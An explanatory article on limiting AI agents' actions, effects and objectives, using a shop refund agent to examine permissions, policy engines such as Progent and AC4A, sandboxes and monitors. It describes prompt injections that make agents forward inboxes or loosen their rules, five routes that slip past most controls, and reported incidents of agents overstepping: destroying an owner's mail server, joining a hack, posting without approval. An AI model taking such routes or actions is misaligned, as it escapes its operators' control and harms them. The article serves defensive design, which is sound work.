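# Limits on actions, limits on effects and limits on objectives in AI agents

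## What the three kinds of limit are

An AI agent is a language model or other AI system that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions, usually through software tools. Companies use agents to answer customers, write and run code, and manage files. The people who deploy an agent can limit which tools and data it may use, which changes it may cause in the world, and what it tries to achieve. Permission systems, the usual safeguard in business software, control the use of tools and data, and limit an agent's effects and objectives only indirectly.

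Agents need limits because they choose their own steps. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) distinguishes a service, which has an implementation behind its interface, from an agent, which can decide what to do to pursue the goals it is given. By that definition, a language model that keeps no memory between requests is not yet an agent, but a system that keeps context, pursues a user's objective and adapts to feedback is.

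*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that the user states a goal but the agent selects the operations, and that different routes to one goal can use different data and have different effects. In its example, an assistant preparing a report from approved records can process them locally or send them to a hosted analysis service. Both routes may produce an equally good report, but the hosted one discloses the records to another party. A finished task therefore doesn't prove that the agent stayed within what its user approved.

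### A customer-service agent

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that handles complaints. It has three tools: `read_order` fetches an order, `send_email` sends a message and `issue_refund` returns money. Each use of a tool is a *tool call*, a request that sends an operation name and arguments to a program or service. When a customer writes that a £40 kettle arrived broken, the agent calls `read_order` with the order number, then `issue_refund` with the order number and the amount, and then `send_email` with an apology.

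An *action limit* restricts which tools, data or operations the agent may use. The shop might allow refunds of up to £100 and block access to its supplier price list. An *effect limit* restricts which changes the agent may cause in the world, whatever actions it takes. The shop might require that nothing the agent does causes a customer to lose an account. An *objective limit* restricts what the agent tries to achieve or how hard it tries. The shop might want the agent to settle the complaint in front of it and then stop, without looking for more ways to raise its satisfaction score.

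A limit on an agent's objectives requires only that describing the agent by its goals and beliefs helps to predict its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of describing a system the intentional stance. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) finds the stance increasingly useful for agents, though he accepts that calculators and compilers are not trying to achieve anything and that the goal belongs to the person who runs them. When an agent books the wrong flight, for example, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

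The three kinds of limit can be defined more precisely using a model from Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011). *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* examines how an auditor could check a rule about purposes. It models the person under audit as a planner in an environment with states *q*, actions *a* and a reward function *r*, which assigns a number to each action in each state according to how well it serves a given purpose. The planner follows a strategy that maximizes its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted, and this produces a sequence [*q*₁, *a*₁, *q*₂, *a*₂, …]. An action limit is a condition on the *a*'s that sometimes depends on the current state, as when the shop allows refunds only on recent orders. An effect limit is a condition on the changes in the *q*'s that the agent brings about. An objective limit is a condition on *r*, which does not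 appear in the sequence.

### Breaking one limit at a time

The agent can break any one of these limits while it keeps the other two.

The shop has forbidden the agent to open the price list, but nobody has locked the folder. While looking for the kettle's warranty terms, the agent opens the list, finds nothing useful and closes it. The agent was working on the right task and changed nothing, but it broke the action limit. It was partly luck that the breach did no harm, because the prices are now in the text the agent works from and could end up in a later email. An organization that forbids the reading itself does not have to rely on every later message leaving the prices out.

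Now take the refund. It is for £40, under the ceiling, on the right order, and it settles the complaint. But the shop's billing software contains an old anti-fraud rule that closes any account with five refunds in a year, and this refund is the fifth. The customer loses the account. The agent made only permitted calls and pursued only the purpose that the shop gave it, so the effect limit alone is broken. (Security researchers have a pair of words for the gap: permission is the right to invoke an operation, and authority covers the effects a program can cause, directly or through other programs.)

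A good purpose does not close this gap either. Levine gives the example of a pizza delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as the destination, so it will set the pizza down in traffic. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a real case of the same kind, in which an agent destroyed its own mail server to protect a secret it was keeping for someone other than its owner. It could have asked that person to change a password, and it failed to recognize that its owner would lose the use of the server. This case is less clear-cut than the refund, because the agent faced a conflict between obeying its owner and keeping the other person's secret. It is not obvious who should have settled that conflict, but losing the owner's email did not help the agent do either.

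An agent can breach the objective limit without breaching the other two. Suppose the shop lets the agent read any order, and between complaints it reads several hundred to work out which towns buy the most kettles, though nobody asked it to. The shop permits each individual call, no record changes, and nobody receives the result. This is still *overreach*, an action beyond what the user authorized, whether or not it does harm.

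A harmless breach of a limit on objectives matters mainly because an agent's purpose also governs what it does next, when its opportunities change. As Levine puts it, the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. An agent can also pick up a purpose that none of its users gave it. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Levine notes that the goal of hacking the site came from another AI agent, not a human. Those agents crossed limits on actions and effects as well, so the incident does not illustrate limits on objectives alone. A message or web page can also supply a purpose when the agent wrongly treats text in it as an instruction, which is known as *prompt injection*.

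A breach of the objective limit is also the hardest to detect. Tschantz and colleagues give the example of a hospital physician who sends a patient's record, including an X-ray, to a private practice that he owns. He may want a diagnosis or the fee, and his action looks the same either way. An auditor who sees only his behaviour can never be certain of his purpose, but she can sometimes rule one out. She models the physician's situation with quality of treatment as the reward and works out the optimal plans. If none of them includes sending the record, he did not send it for treatment. For example, if he had sent the record before taking the X-ray, a practice that works only on X-rays would have had no use for it.

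The same reasoning applies to the kettle survey. No sensible plan for settling one complaint involves reading several hundred strangers' orders, so the shop can use the log of calls to rule out that purpose, though it cannot identify the real purpose from the log. The method is less reliable for agents because it assumes that whoever is being audited plans optimally and leaves out redundant steps, meaning steps that could be removed without making the plan any less effective. Agents are often clumsy, and an agent that reads twenty orders when it needs only one may still be pursuing the right purpose.

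### Where an action ends and its effect begins

The definitions above treat actions and effects as separate things, but how separate they are depends on how one describes them. "Delete file" names an effect, because the file is gone if the operation succeeds. "Run this command" means only that some text will go to the computer's command interpreter, and the result may be a deleted file, a sent message or nothing. A reader can therefore learn a good deal about what may happen from a permission to delete one named file, but almost nothing from a permission to run commands. Most tools lie somewhere in between. For example, the name `issue_refund` describes the movement of money but doesn't mention the closed account.

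Philosophers know this as a problem about the individuation of actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who moves her head and, in doing so, may be agreeing with someone or shaking off an insect. One can hold that the movement generates further actions, or that there is a single action with many descriptions. Donald Davidson proposed that an action is something an agent does that is intentional under some description. The destruction of the mail server fits this well because it was deliberate under the description "protecting the secret", though it was an oversight under the description "cutting off the owner's email".

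Rule writers can distinguish an action limit from an effect limit without settling the philosophical question of how actions and effects differ. They can check whether the rule still applies if the agent reaches the same result by another operation. The same policy wording, such as "No deletion of customer records", can express either kind of limit. It is an action limit if it only blocks a tool called `delete_record`. It is an effect limit if it also covers overwriting the record with blanks or starting a clean-up program that removes it overnight.

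A tool's name can also go out of date. Zhou and Zhang point out that a tool may start forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same. They suggest *effect contracts*, explicit descriptions of what an operation may access, send and change, which a checking program could compare with the approved policy. But if a contract omits an effect, the check will miss it, and if the contract lists effects that cannot occur, the check will block legitimate work.

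### Capability control, motivation selection and side effects

In AI safety, the split between limiting what a system can do and shaping what it wants to do goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which is concerned with machines far more capable than people. Bostrom called the first way of controlling them *capability control* and the second *motivation selection*. A commentary on the relevant chapter, *bostrom on superintelligence 6* (2014), explains that capability control is meant to keep people safe whatever the machine's motives.

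According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 13*, Bostrom's capability controls include boxing (minimizing the AI's contact with the outside world), stunting (restricting its abilities or information) and tripwires (tests that shut it down if it crosses a boundary). He also includes incentives, which leave the AI's abilities alone and arrange its surroundings to give it reason to cooperate. The companion notes, *Superintelligence 14*, list the forms of motivation selection, of which *domesticity* is the closest to an objective limit. Under domesticity, the AI's goals limit what it wants to interfere with. Bostrom thought this might combine well with physical containment, since a confined AI would then have no wish to get out.

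Bostrom's division has no separate category for limits on effects. Boxing limits an AI's channels and domesticity limits what it wants, and both are meant to keep the consequences in check. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) made effects a research problem in their own right. It describes a robot whose designer rewards it for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward covers only the box. Unrequested changes like this are called *side effects*. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list every possible disruption in advance. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment in effect gives no weight to the others, so an agent that optimizes it may cause major damage for a tiny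 gain on the task.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the ideal reward into a task component and an environment component, which covers how the agent should behave whatever its task. The paper explains that designers easily get the environment component wrong because they readily think of what matters for the agent's job, but this component has to cover everything else that could go wrong. Researchers have tried to approximate it with impact measures, which are formulas that score how much an agent changes its surroundings.

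An effect limit can thus be part of an agent's objective. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes *transient goals*, which direct an agent to a specific target, from *invariant goals*, which it must maintain continuously, such as a positive bank balance. Settling the kettle complaint is a transient goal, while keeping customers' accounts open could be an invariant one. The shop could also enforce the same limit outside the agent, by having the billing software hold every closure until a member of staff confirms it.

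### Three questions to ask of a mechanism

Action limits are about operations and data, effect limits are about changes in the world, and objective limits are about purposes. The content of a rule shows which kind it is, while the place where the rule operates is a poor guide. If the shop adds "never cause an account to close" to the agent's written instructions, it has stated an effect limit, even though it relies on the agent to follow those instructions.

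When a program that checks tool calls makes its decision, it has only an operation name and some arguments. For the fifth refund, these are `issue_refund`, an order number and £40, all of which are valid. The number of earlier refunds, which is what matters here, is stored in the billing software, and the closure has not happened yet. Evidence about purpose is even scarcer. The people who investigated the Hugging Face incident could read transcripts in which the agents reasoned step by step towards the hack, but Levine reports that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down.

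One question to ask about any limit is what the agent could still do if the mechanism worked perfectly. Zhou and Zhang want evaluations to include the unauthorized effects that a system leaves possible, as well as the behaviour that testers observe, because an agent may never use its excess access in an ordinary run. For example, the shop's £100 ceiling on refunds may hold through a year of honest complaints, but on any day of that year the agent could have refunded £99 to every customer on record.

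## Permissions and sandboxes

When the shop's agent asks for a £40 refund, a current enterprise platform may check the request at five points. It identifies the agent, checks the agent's access token, and compares the tool and its arguments with a written policy. The billing service then runs its own check, and a sandbox confines any code the agent runs. Each check uses different information, and a call can pass all five without being what the shop wanted.

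### One refund through five checks

The platform reads a credential that the agent's program presents, such as a signed certificate, and decides which registered agent made the call. It does not consider the order or the amount at this step. A company can skip this step by letting the agent work under an employee's login, but Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, warn that the agent then inherits all of the employee's access but not the employee's habits in using it. An agent can read the full text of every record within reach, whereas a person opens one record and chooses what to copy. Identity products such as Microsoft Entra Agent ID give an agent its own entry in the company's directory, so administrators can grant and withdraw its access separately. The platform has to supply this identity itself, because an agent that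 could name itself in the call could escape the policy written for it.

OAuth is a standard that lets a person or company give a program limited access to a service without sharing a password. The program receives an access token, which it attaches to its requests. The token carries *scopes*, which are labels for kinds of access, such as `files:read`. The receiving server checks the token's expiry date, intended recipient and scopes to decide whether the token is valid there and covers the requested kind of operation.

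The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, requires the agent's software to name the server it wants a token for and requires servers to validate the tokens they receive. WorkOS, which sells identity software, explains that this stops anyone from using a token for one server at another. The protocol also advises the agent's software to request only the scopes it needs. The software asks for the scope named in the server's first refusal or, if the refusal names none, for every scope on the server's published list. In that case, how narrow the request is depends on how narrow the server's developer made the list.

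The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, notes that long tasks can require additional privileges as new information arrives. When an agent needs more access, the server returns an error naming the missing scopes, and the software requests the old and new scopes together. Scopes therefore tend to accumulate during a task, and a late step may run with access that only an early step needed.

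Some tool connections never go through this process. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), an earlier revision of the specification, makes the scheme optional and defines it only for connections over HTTP, the web's protocol. It advises against using the scheme for tool servers that communicate with the agent through standard input and output, as local servers usually do.

Scopes are also coarse. One called `refunds:write` covers both a £40 refund and a £4,000 refund. Zhou and Zhang show how a finer limit can disappear at this step. In their example, a user approves sending one summary to Alice, and the written policy records both restrictions. The system then issues a credential that grants a general right to send mail. The mail service validates the credential correctly but has no information about Alice or the summary. OAuth extensions can carry more detail. According to Millstone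 and colleagues, these help when the service that issues tokens knows the agent's assignment and every receiving service can apply the detail.

The shop can enforce its £100 ceiling with a *policy engine*, a program that compares each call with written rules. The engine reads the agent's identity, the tool name and the arguments, and decides whether to allow the call, block it or hold it for approval. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore platform applies rules in a language called Cedar to agents' tool calls. In simplified Cedar, the shop's rule might look like this:

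```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"complaints",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
) when { context.amount <= 100 };
```

Cedar blocks a call unless a `permit` rule matches it, and a matching `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has allow, ask and deny rules. A deny rule overrides the other two, and an ask rule pauses the call until a person decides. In an optional mode, an automatic reviewer handles many of these approvals instead.

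Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda describe a policy engine with two levels. The owner of the data sets the maximum access, and a second policy for the individual agent can only narrow it, so the people who build the agent cannot restore access the owner withheld. The engine also filters replies, removing records or fields before they reach the agent.

They tested a simplified version with four models and mock copies of two workplace services, Jira and ServiceNow. They counted a failure when protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change went through. In the main comparison, failures fell from 57.6% of trials to 0.2%. The agents fulfilled fewer requests, 60.9% instead of 79.1%, but completed more useful work without violations. In four answers, the agent gave an exact protected value that it had never received but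 had worked out from data it was allowed to see.

The billing service makes the fourth check, using its own records to check whether the order exists, whether it has already been refunded, and whether this credential may issue refunds at all. The shop could most easily catch the fifth refund of the year here, since the service already holds the customer's history. But the service has no record of the complaint, so it would also approve a £40 refund on somebody else's order.

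Code that an agent writes needs a separate control. Suppose the kettle came in a bundle, and the agent writes a short script to work out the kettle's share of the price. The policy engine receives the request to run the script, but its refund rule does not apply to what the script does. A *sandbox* restricts the files, processes and network addresses that the script can reach. It intercepts the script's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to an address, and allows or blocks each one. The sandbox has no information about orders or refunds, but it can stop the script from using a key left in a configuration file to contact the billing service directly, which would bypass the policy engine.

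### Least privilege

These checks enforce whatever the shop has granted. The standard advice on how much to grant comes from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their principle of *least privilege* is that every program and user should work with only the privileges needed for the job. They also called for *complete mediation*, a check on every access to every protected object.

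Administrators often use role-based rules. They attach permissions to a role, such as "complaints agent", and assign the role to people or programs. A role is easy to review, but it has to cover every complaint the agent might receive, so it grants more access than any one complaint requires. Attribute-based rules depend on properties of the caller, the object and the surroundings at the time of the call (Sharma and Grossman, *AC4A*, 2026). The shop could allow a refund only if the order belongs to the customer whose complaint is open. That rule would stop the refund on somebody else's order, provided the platform passes the complaint's details to the policy engine.

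IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* reports on a survey of 202 IT and security leaders by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates. In the survey, 32.7% of organizations grant agents least-privilege access, while 48.5% felt very confident that their agents have no more access than they need. Only 34.2% evaluate authorization when an agent tries to act, while 37.6% evaluate it through periodic policy reviews and 21.3% rely on standing permissions.

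Cequence, the security company that commissioned the survey, sells products for controlling agents. It puts the share with any confidence at 94%. All respondents worked at firms with at least 1,000 employees and described their own practice. 65% said that an agent had acted outside its intended scope, which the survey report attributes to excess access. The published figures cannot support that explanation because they do not compare firms that grant least privilege with firms that don't.

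### How the plan changes the permissions needed

Least privilege is harder to apply when the job has no fixed set of steps. Zhou and Zhang's example of the report that an agent can prepare locally or through a hosted service has two answers to the question of which permissions the task needs. They express the choice formally. Let *g* be the goal and Π_q(*g*) the set of plans that achieve it with at least quality *q*. Let *A*(π) be the permissions that a plan π requires, and *G* the permissions currently granted. The agent should look for a plan

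π ∈ Π_q(*g*) such that *A*(π) ⊆ *G*.

In words, the plan must be good enough, and everything it needs must already fall within what the user has granted.

For the broken kettle, one plan reads the order and refunds it. Another first sends the customer's purchase history to an outside fraud-scoring service. Suppose the shop would accept either result. A program that trims permissions to exactly what the second plan uses will still allow the transfer, even though the task doesn't require it. Zhou and Zhang therefore distinguish systems such as MiniScope, which selects permissions for a plan the agent has already proposed, from systems such as Prudentia, which uses policies to guide the planning itself.

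If no plan fits the current permissions, the agent's software can request a specific extension, offer a reduced result or ask the user to clarify. Sometimes neither of two plans is clearly less intrusive. One may need sensitive local files while the other discloses less sensitive data to an outside company, and the choice then depends on the user's policy. The agent may also need to explore before it can tell which plans are possible. Zhou and Zhang suggest first granting limited access for this exploration, then asking for separate approval if the chosen plan needs more.

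The condition constrains only permissions, so the refund that closes the customer's account still satisfies it.

### Progent and rules that change during a task

No administrator can write a separate policy for every complaint in advance. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the rules for each task, and ordinary software enforces them. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments. The conditions can compare numbers, test whether a value is on a list, or match a text pattern. The shop's ceiling would be a rule that allows `issue_refund` when the amount is at most 100.

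Progent checks each call against the forbid rules, then the allow rules, and blocks it if it matches neither. A blocked call triggers a fallback, which can stop the agent, ask the user what to do, or return an error message. In the experiments, the message told the agent to try other tools or arguments and continue the task. This helps an honest agent recover from a mistake, but it also encourages an agent to look for another route to the same result, and an action limit may not cover that route.

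The rules have to change as the agent learns more. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has sent by email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The agent then finds that the list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the language model proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains a prompt injection telling the agent to forward the inbox to an outsider, and the model may propose a rule that allows it.

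Progent separates these proposals by comparing what the old and new policies allow. Here *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows (the earlier formula used *A* for the permissions a plan needs). A new policy *P*′ is a narrowing if *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), meaning that the old policy already allowed every call the new one allows. Otherwise it is an expansion. An SMT solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can all be true at once, checks this for every tool and all possible arguments. If the model lowers the refund ceiling from £100 to £50, the change takes effect automatically. If it proposes £200, the solver can find a call that only the new policy allows, such as a refund of £150, so the change requires approval.

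Between approvals, the set of allowed calls cannot grow, a property Shi and colleagues call *monotonic confinement*. It holds even if an injected message has fooled the language model, because the solver examines only the rules the model proposes. However, the guarantee applies to individual calls, so a limit on the total refunded would need a record of earlier calls.

Shi and colleagues evaluated Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, Slack and office tasks while reading data that contains prompt injections. The attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time with no defence and 1.0% with Progent, and the agents remained about as useful. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which also wrote the rules. The researchers left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a particular hotel, because a permitted booking can serve the attacker without breaking any rule.

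The 1.0% comes from a setting where the software automatically approved every expansion, to represent a careless user. Monotonic confinement offers no protection there, so the result depends on how well the language model wrote the rules. Its initial policies alone reduced attack success to 2.5%. When a person with strong security awareness reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few to approve.

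The gain is smaller when the model itself resists injections. With Claude Sonnet 4 running the agent, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate ones, and the researchers doubt that people could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust.

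*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people often get wrong. It adds that Progent checks only tool calls, so it would not stop an attack that makes the agent give its user false information. Another objection is that malicious text in a tool's result could lead the update step to relax the rules. Requiring approval for expansions addresses this last problem if the approver is careful. Shi and colleagues also tested injections written to obtain looser rules, and even with every expansion approved, attack success rose only slightly.

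### From arguments to resources

Rules about arguments bring an action limit closer to an effect limit. An agent with unconditional permission to call `issue_refund` can refund any sum the billing service will accept. Capping the amount at £100 prevents any single call from refunding more, because that argument sets how much money the tool will move. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a defence that selects whole tools for each task and ignores arguments. That defence did worse on security and usefulness because it had to either remove a tool entirely or allow every use of it.

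The ceiling limits effects only as far as the argument describes them. It does not cover the closed account, two £90 refunds on one order, or any other tool that gives away money, such as an `issue_voucher` tool with no ceiling of its own.

AC4A, Sharma and Grossman's system, addresses the problem of the second tool by attaching permissions to resources instead of tools. An application arranges its resources in a tree. A calendar might be divided into years, months and days. Each permission combines a place in the tree with an action such as *read*, *write* or *create*. When the agent makes a call, a *permission function* supplied by the application determines from the arguments what access the call needs. A request for events from 1 to 31 January needs read access to January. AC4A blocks the call unless the user has granted all the access it needs.

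The same permissions apply when an agent works through a web page. AC4A covers restricted parts of the page before the agent sees it. In a demonstration with a calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet, an agent with read access to June could not read July or add an event in June. It could search for flights, but booking one required permission for that flight, and reading the credit card required another. Sharma and Grossman deliberately triggered these requests to show the mechanism. They did not measure how many attacks AC4A stops or how much useful work it prevents.

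In the shop, one permission to reduce a customer's balance could govern both refunds and vouchers. It would still apply if the agent switched tools, which makes it closer to an effect limit than Progent's rule on `issue_refund` is. But AC4A cannot yet put a condition on an amount, so a rule for purchases under $200 would require the application to define those purchases as a separate resource. Permissions also last until the user removes them, so an agent given write access to a date to change one meeting could later delete another on the same day.

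AC4A also depends on the application's developer. If the permission function indicates that a call needs access only to January when the call also reads part of February, AC4A will allow the call. The shop's developer would likewise have to know about the old anti-fraud rule and list account closure as a possible effect of a refund.

### Actions that bypass the checks

Progent checks tool calls because, according to Shi and colleagues, all of an agent's external effects pass through them. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) examined how fully different checks cover an agent's actions. They listed 15 paths by which an agent can act and eight arrangements of controls, including one with no controls. An action is *checked* if a control evaluates it, *prevented* if something outside the policy, such as a network filter, blocks it, and *bypassed* if neither happens.

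The table gives their analysis for five of the arrangements. The harness is the program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, and the kernel is the core of the operating system. The middle column leaves out paths whose outcome depends on details of the installation.

| Where the check sits | Paths always checked, out of 15 | What the check can read |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for tool servers reached over HTTP | 1 | Contents of the request and its headers |
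| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct network access blocked | 3, with 1 more prevented | Contents of the request and its headers |
| The harness's own permission system | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | Argument values |
| Kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

Five of the paths bypass every control outside the kernel. A tool running inside the harness can write a file or open a connection directly. The agent can pass a request to a local helper program that relays it elsewhere, submit a job to a scheduler, or start a background process that keeps running after the original call ends. A tool server can also send requests back into the harness.

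Toyoda and colleagues then replayed a fixed set of 15 actions under each arrangement, while a separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. No language model chose the actions, so every run was the same. Together, a gateway and the harness's own permission system checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, including file writes, direct network connections and access to credentials, took effect without any policy evaluation. Adding a second check at the tool-call level gave the policy more information about the tool calls but did not cover the other eight actions.

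The kernel covers more paths but provides less information about each. A kernel-level check might show that a process opened a file but not which tool or task was responsible. Products can also check fewer actions than their position in the kernel allows. ActPlane, the product that Toyoda and colleagues tested, checked seven of the 15 actions and missed eight, including all seven tool calls. The experiments cover only four of the 15 paths, and the results for the others come from analysis of the designs. The study measured coverage, not the quality of the policies, so a "checked" action may still have received the wrong decision.

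Prevention can close some of the gaps. When Toyoda and colleagues blocked outbound connections except through approved routes, both direct network actions failed, as the kernel sensor confirmed. In the shop, a sandbox around the bundle-price script could likewise block direct access to the billing service without having to recognize a refund. But the agent still needs a route to the gateway, and the sandbox does not limit the refunds sent by that route.

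## Why permissions bound effects only loosely

A permission covers an operation, but the operation's effects depend on how the rest of the system responds, so a refund can pass every check and still have effects that no check examined. Mark Miller and Jonathan Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* (2003), a paper on access control, distinguishes a program's *permission* to use what it can reach directly from its *authority*, the effects it can cause directly or through other programs.

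In August 2026, Alan Karp gave an example in *Permity* (Nicol, 2026), a mailing-list thread about the words "permission" and "authority". A website keeps its home page in a file that only the administrator and the web server have permission to read. When a visitor requests the page, the server reads the file and sends back its contents. The visitor therefore has the authority to see what is in the file without having permission to read it. Someone who looked only at permissions would wrongly conclude that the file is a safe place for secrets.

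Karp also pointed out that authority can change while permission stays the same, because authority depends on the behaviour of whatever the program invokes. The shop's agent can close a customer's account only because the billing software contains the anti-fraud rule. If the shop deleted that rule, the agent would lose this authority but keep its permission to call `issue_refund`. Another participant in the thread objected that "has authority" suggests that somebody gave approval. Miller and Shapiro's sense of the term doesn't imply approval, so the agent had authority to close the account even though the shop never approved it.

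### A reliable "no" and a "maybe"

Miller and Shapiro draw each permission as an arrow from a program to something it can use. In their model, a program can affect the rest of the system only by sending messages along its arrows, and it can gain new arrows only through existing ones. If no chain of arrows leads from the agent to the payroll records, the agent cannot change a salary, however it behaves. If a chain exists, the agent may be able to change one, depending on what the programs along the chain do. Permissions therefore bound effects only conservatively, because an analyst who knows only the arrows has to assume that every program will misuse whatever it can reach. The analysis also leaves out covert channels, such as a signal hidden in the timing of requests.

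The "no" makes a sandbox without network access worth having, but the "maybe" is often too broad to be useful. For example, `send_email` connects the agent to every customer, supplier and colleague, each of whom can act on an email using their own permissions. From the arrows alone, we can conclude only that the agent might cause almost anything that a person with an email address could do.

An analyst can set a tighter bound on what might happen by studying how some of the programs behave. In one of Miller and Shapiro's examples, a program called Alice lets another, Bob, use a third, Carol, for a limited time. Alice does this by giving Bob access to a go-between, called a caretaker, which forwards Bob's requests to Carol until Alice switches it off. From the arrows alone, an analyst has to allow that the caretaker might one day give Bob direct access to Carol, but the caretaker's code shows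 that it never will. A list of the programs with permission to use Carol understates who can use it, because it omits Bob even while Bob's requests are reaching Carol.

The shop can apply the same method. An agent's behaviour is hard to predict, so the shop assumes the agent will make any call it has permission to make. The billing software is ordinary code, so a programmer can read it and find that the fifth refund in a year closes an account. This gives the shop a much more useful bound, but somebody has to repeat the work for every program that a refund sets off. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later gave formal definitions of such bounds. It distinguishes current from eventual bounds, and bounds based on behaviour from bounds based only on connections.

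Minimizing an agent's permissions, as one reading of least privilege requires, does not necessarily minimize its authority. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. `cp` receives two file names, so it must be able to open any file the user might name. `cat`, used with redirection, receives two files the user's command shell has already opened, and needs no other file access. The shop could likewise give its agent a refund tool already tied to the open order, instead of one that accepts any order number.

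### Gaps between a refund and its effects

The same call can have different effects at different times, because its effects depend on the state of the system when it runs. For example, the calls that issue a customer's fourth and fifth refunds of the year may have identical arguments, yet only the fifth closes the account. *It's Not Just What Agents Can Do* (2026) gives the example of an agent that moves records from one system to another. The agent can safely delete the originals once it has verified the backup, but using the same permission earlier may permanently destroy the data.

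The approval for a call can also lapse. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested five models on service tasks after owner changes that the agents weren't told about. All five usually completed the tasks through unauthorized effects. Notifying the agents of the changes helped them stay within their authority, so part of the problem was missing information.

Permitted calls also add up. Under a rule that allows refunds of up to £100, an agent can issue forty refunds of £95 and give away £3,800. The total is even easier to miss when several agents share the work. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to buy one item, and the agent delegates the purchase to two others, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. A single agent can also buy two items by retrying a purchase request that timed out, since the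 first attempt may have succeeded. The service may not recognize the retry as a duplicate if the agent has changed the arguments or switched tools.

Other programs and people react to what an agent does, and they act with their own permissions. Futurism, drawing on reporting by The Information and The Verge, described an incident at Meta in March 2026 in which a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which contained inaccurate information, and for almost two hours engineers had access to company and user data they were not approved to view. Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level on its scale.

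A Meta spokesperson said that nobody had mishandled user data and that the agent had only answered a question. Meta attributed the outcome to people, noting that a disclaimer marked the answer as automated and that the engineer who acted on it could have made other checks. The agent posted the answer without approval, so a check on forum posts might have stopped this incident. That check would not have helped if the first engineer had read the answer, believed it and approved the post. The agent did not need permission to change access settings, because its advice reached someone who could change them.

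Information can spread after an agent has read it. Suppose the agent emails the kettle's manufacturer about the fault and includes the customer's name and address from the order. The shop permits the agent to read orders and to send email, so neither action is blocked. The manufacturer can now store the address or share it with others, and the shop's permissions don't apply to the manufacturer. The shop could withdraw the agent's access to orders, but as Zhou and Zhang note, this cannot recall information that a recipient already has.

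Some harm appears only later. Zhou and Zhang point out that a tool can schedule an action for later without its interface showing this. Suppose the shop's purchasing program counts the refunds for each product every quarter and stops ordering products with too many. An agent that refunds kettles too generously in January could cause the shop to run out of them in April. The policy engine would find nothing wrong when it approved the January refunds. Cancelling the agent's credential in February would not help, because the refunds would already be in the records that the purchasing program counts.

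### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor that remembers earlier calls can close some of these gaps. In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider examined which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a program run and stops it just before a violation. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), restate his result. An *execution* χ is the sequence of events that the monitor can observe in one run, and χ[..*i*] is the first *i* of those events. If a monitor can enforce a policy *P* on programs, there is a test *P̂* of single executions such that, for every program *M*:

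- *P*(*M*) holds exactly when *P̂*(χ) holds for every execution χ of *M*;
- if *P̂*(χ) holds, then *P̂*(χ[..*i*]) holds for every *i*;
- if *P̂*(χ) fails, then *P̂*(χ[..*i*]) fails for some *i*.

The three conditions are that each run can be judged separately, that a good run is good at every point along the way, and that a bad run has already gone wrong after some finite number of events. Policies that meet these conditions are *safety properties*, which forbid some bad event. Hamlen and colleagues found safety properties that no monitor can enforce, even though a computer can check any finite run against them. The theorem is therefore most useful for identifying policies that no monitor can enforce.

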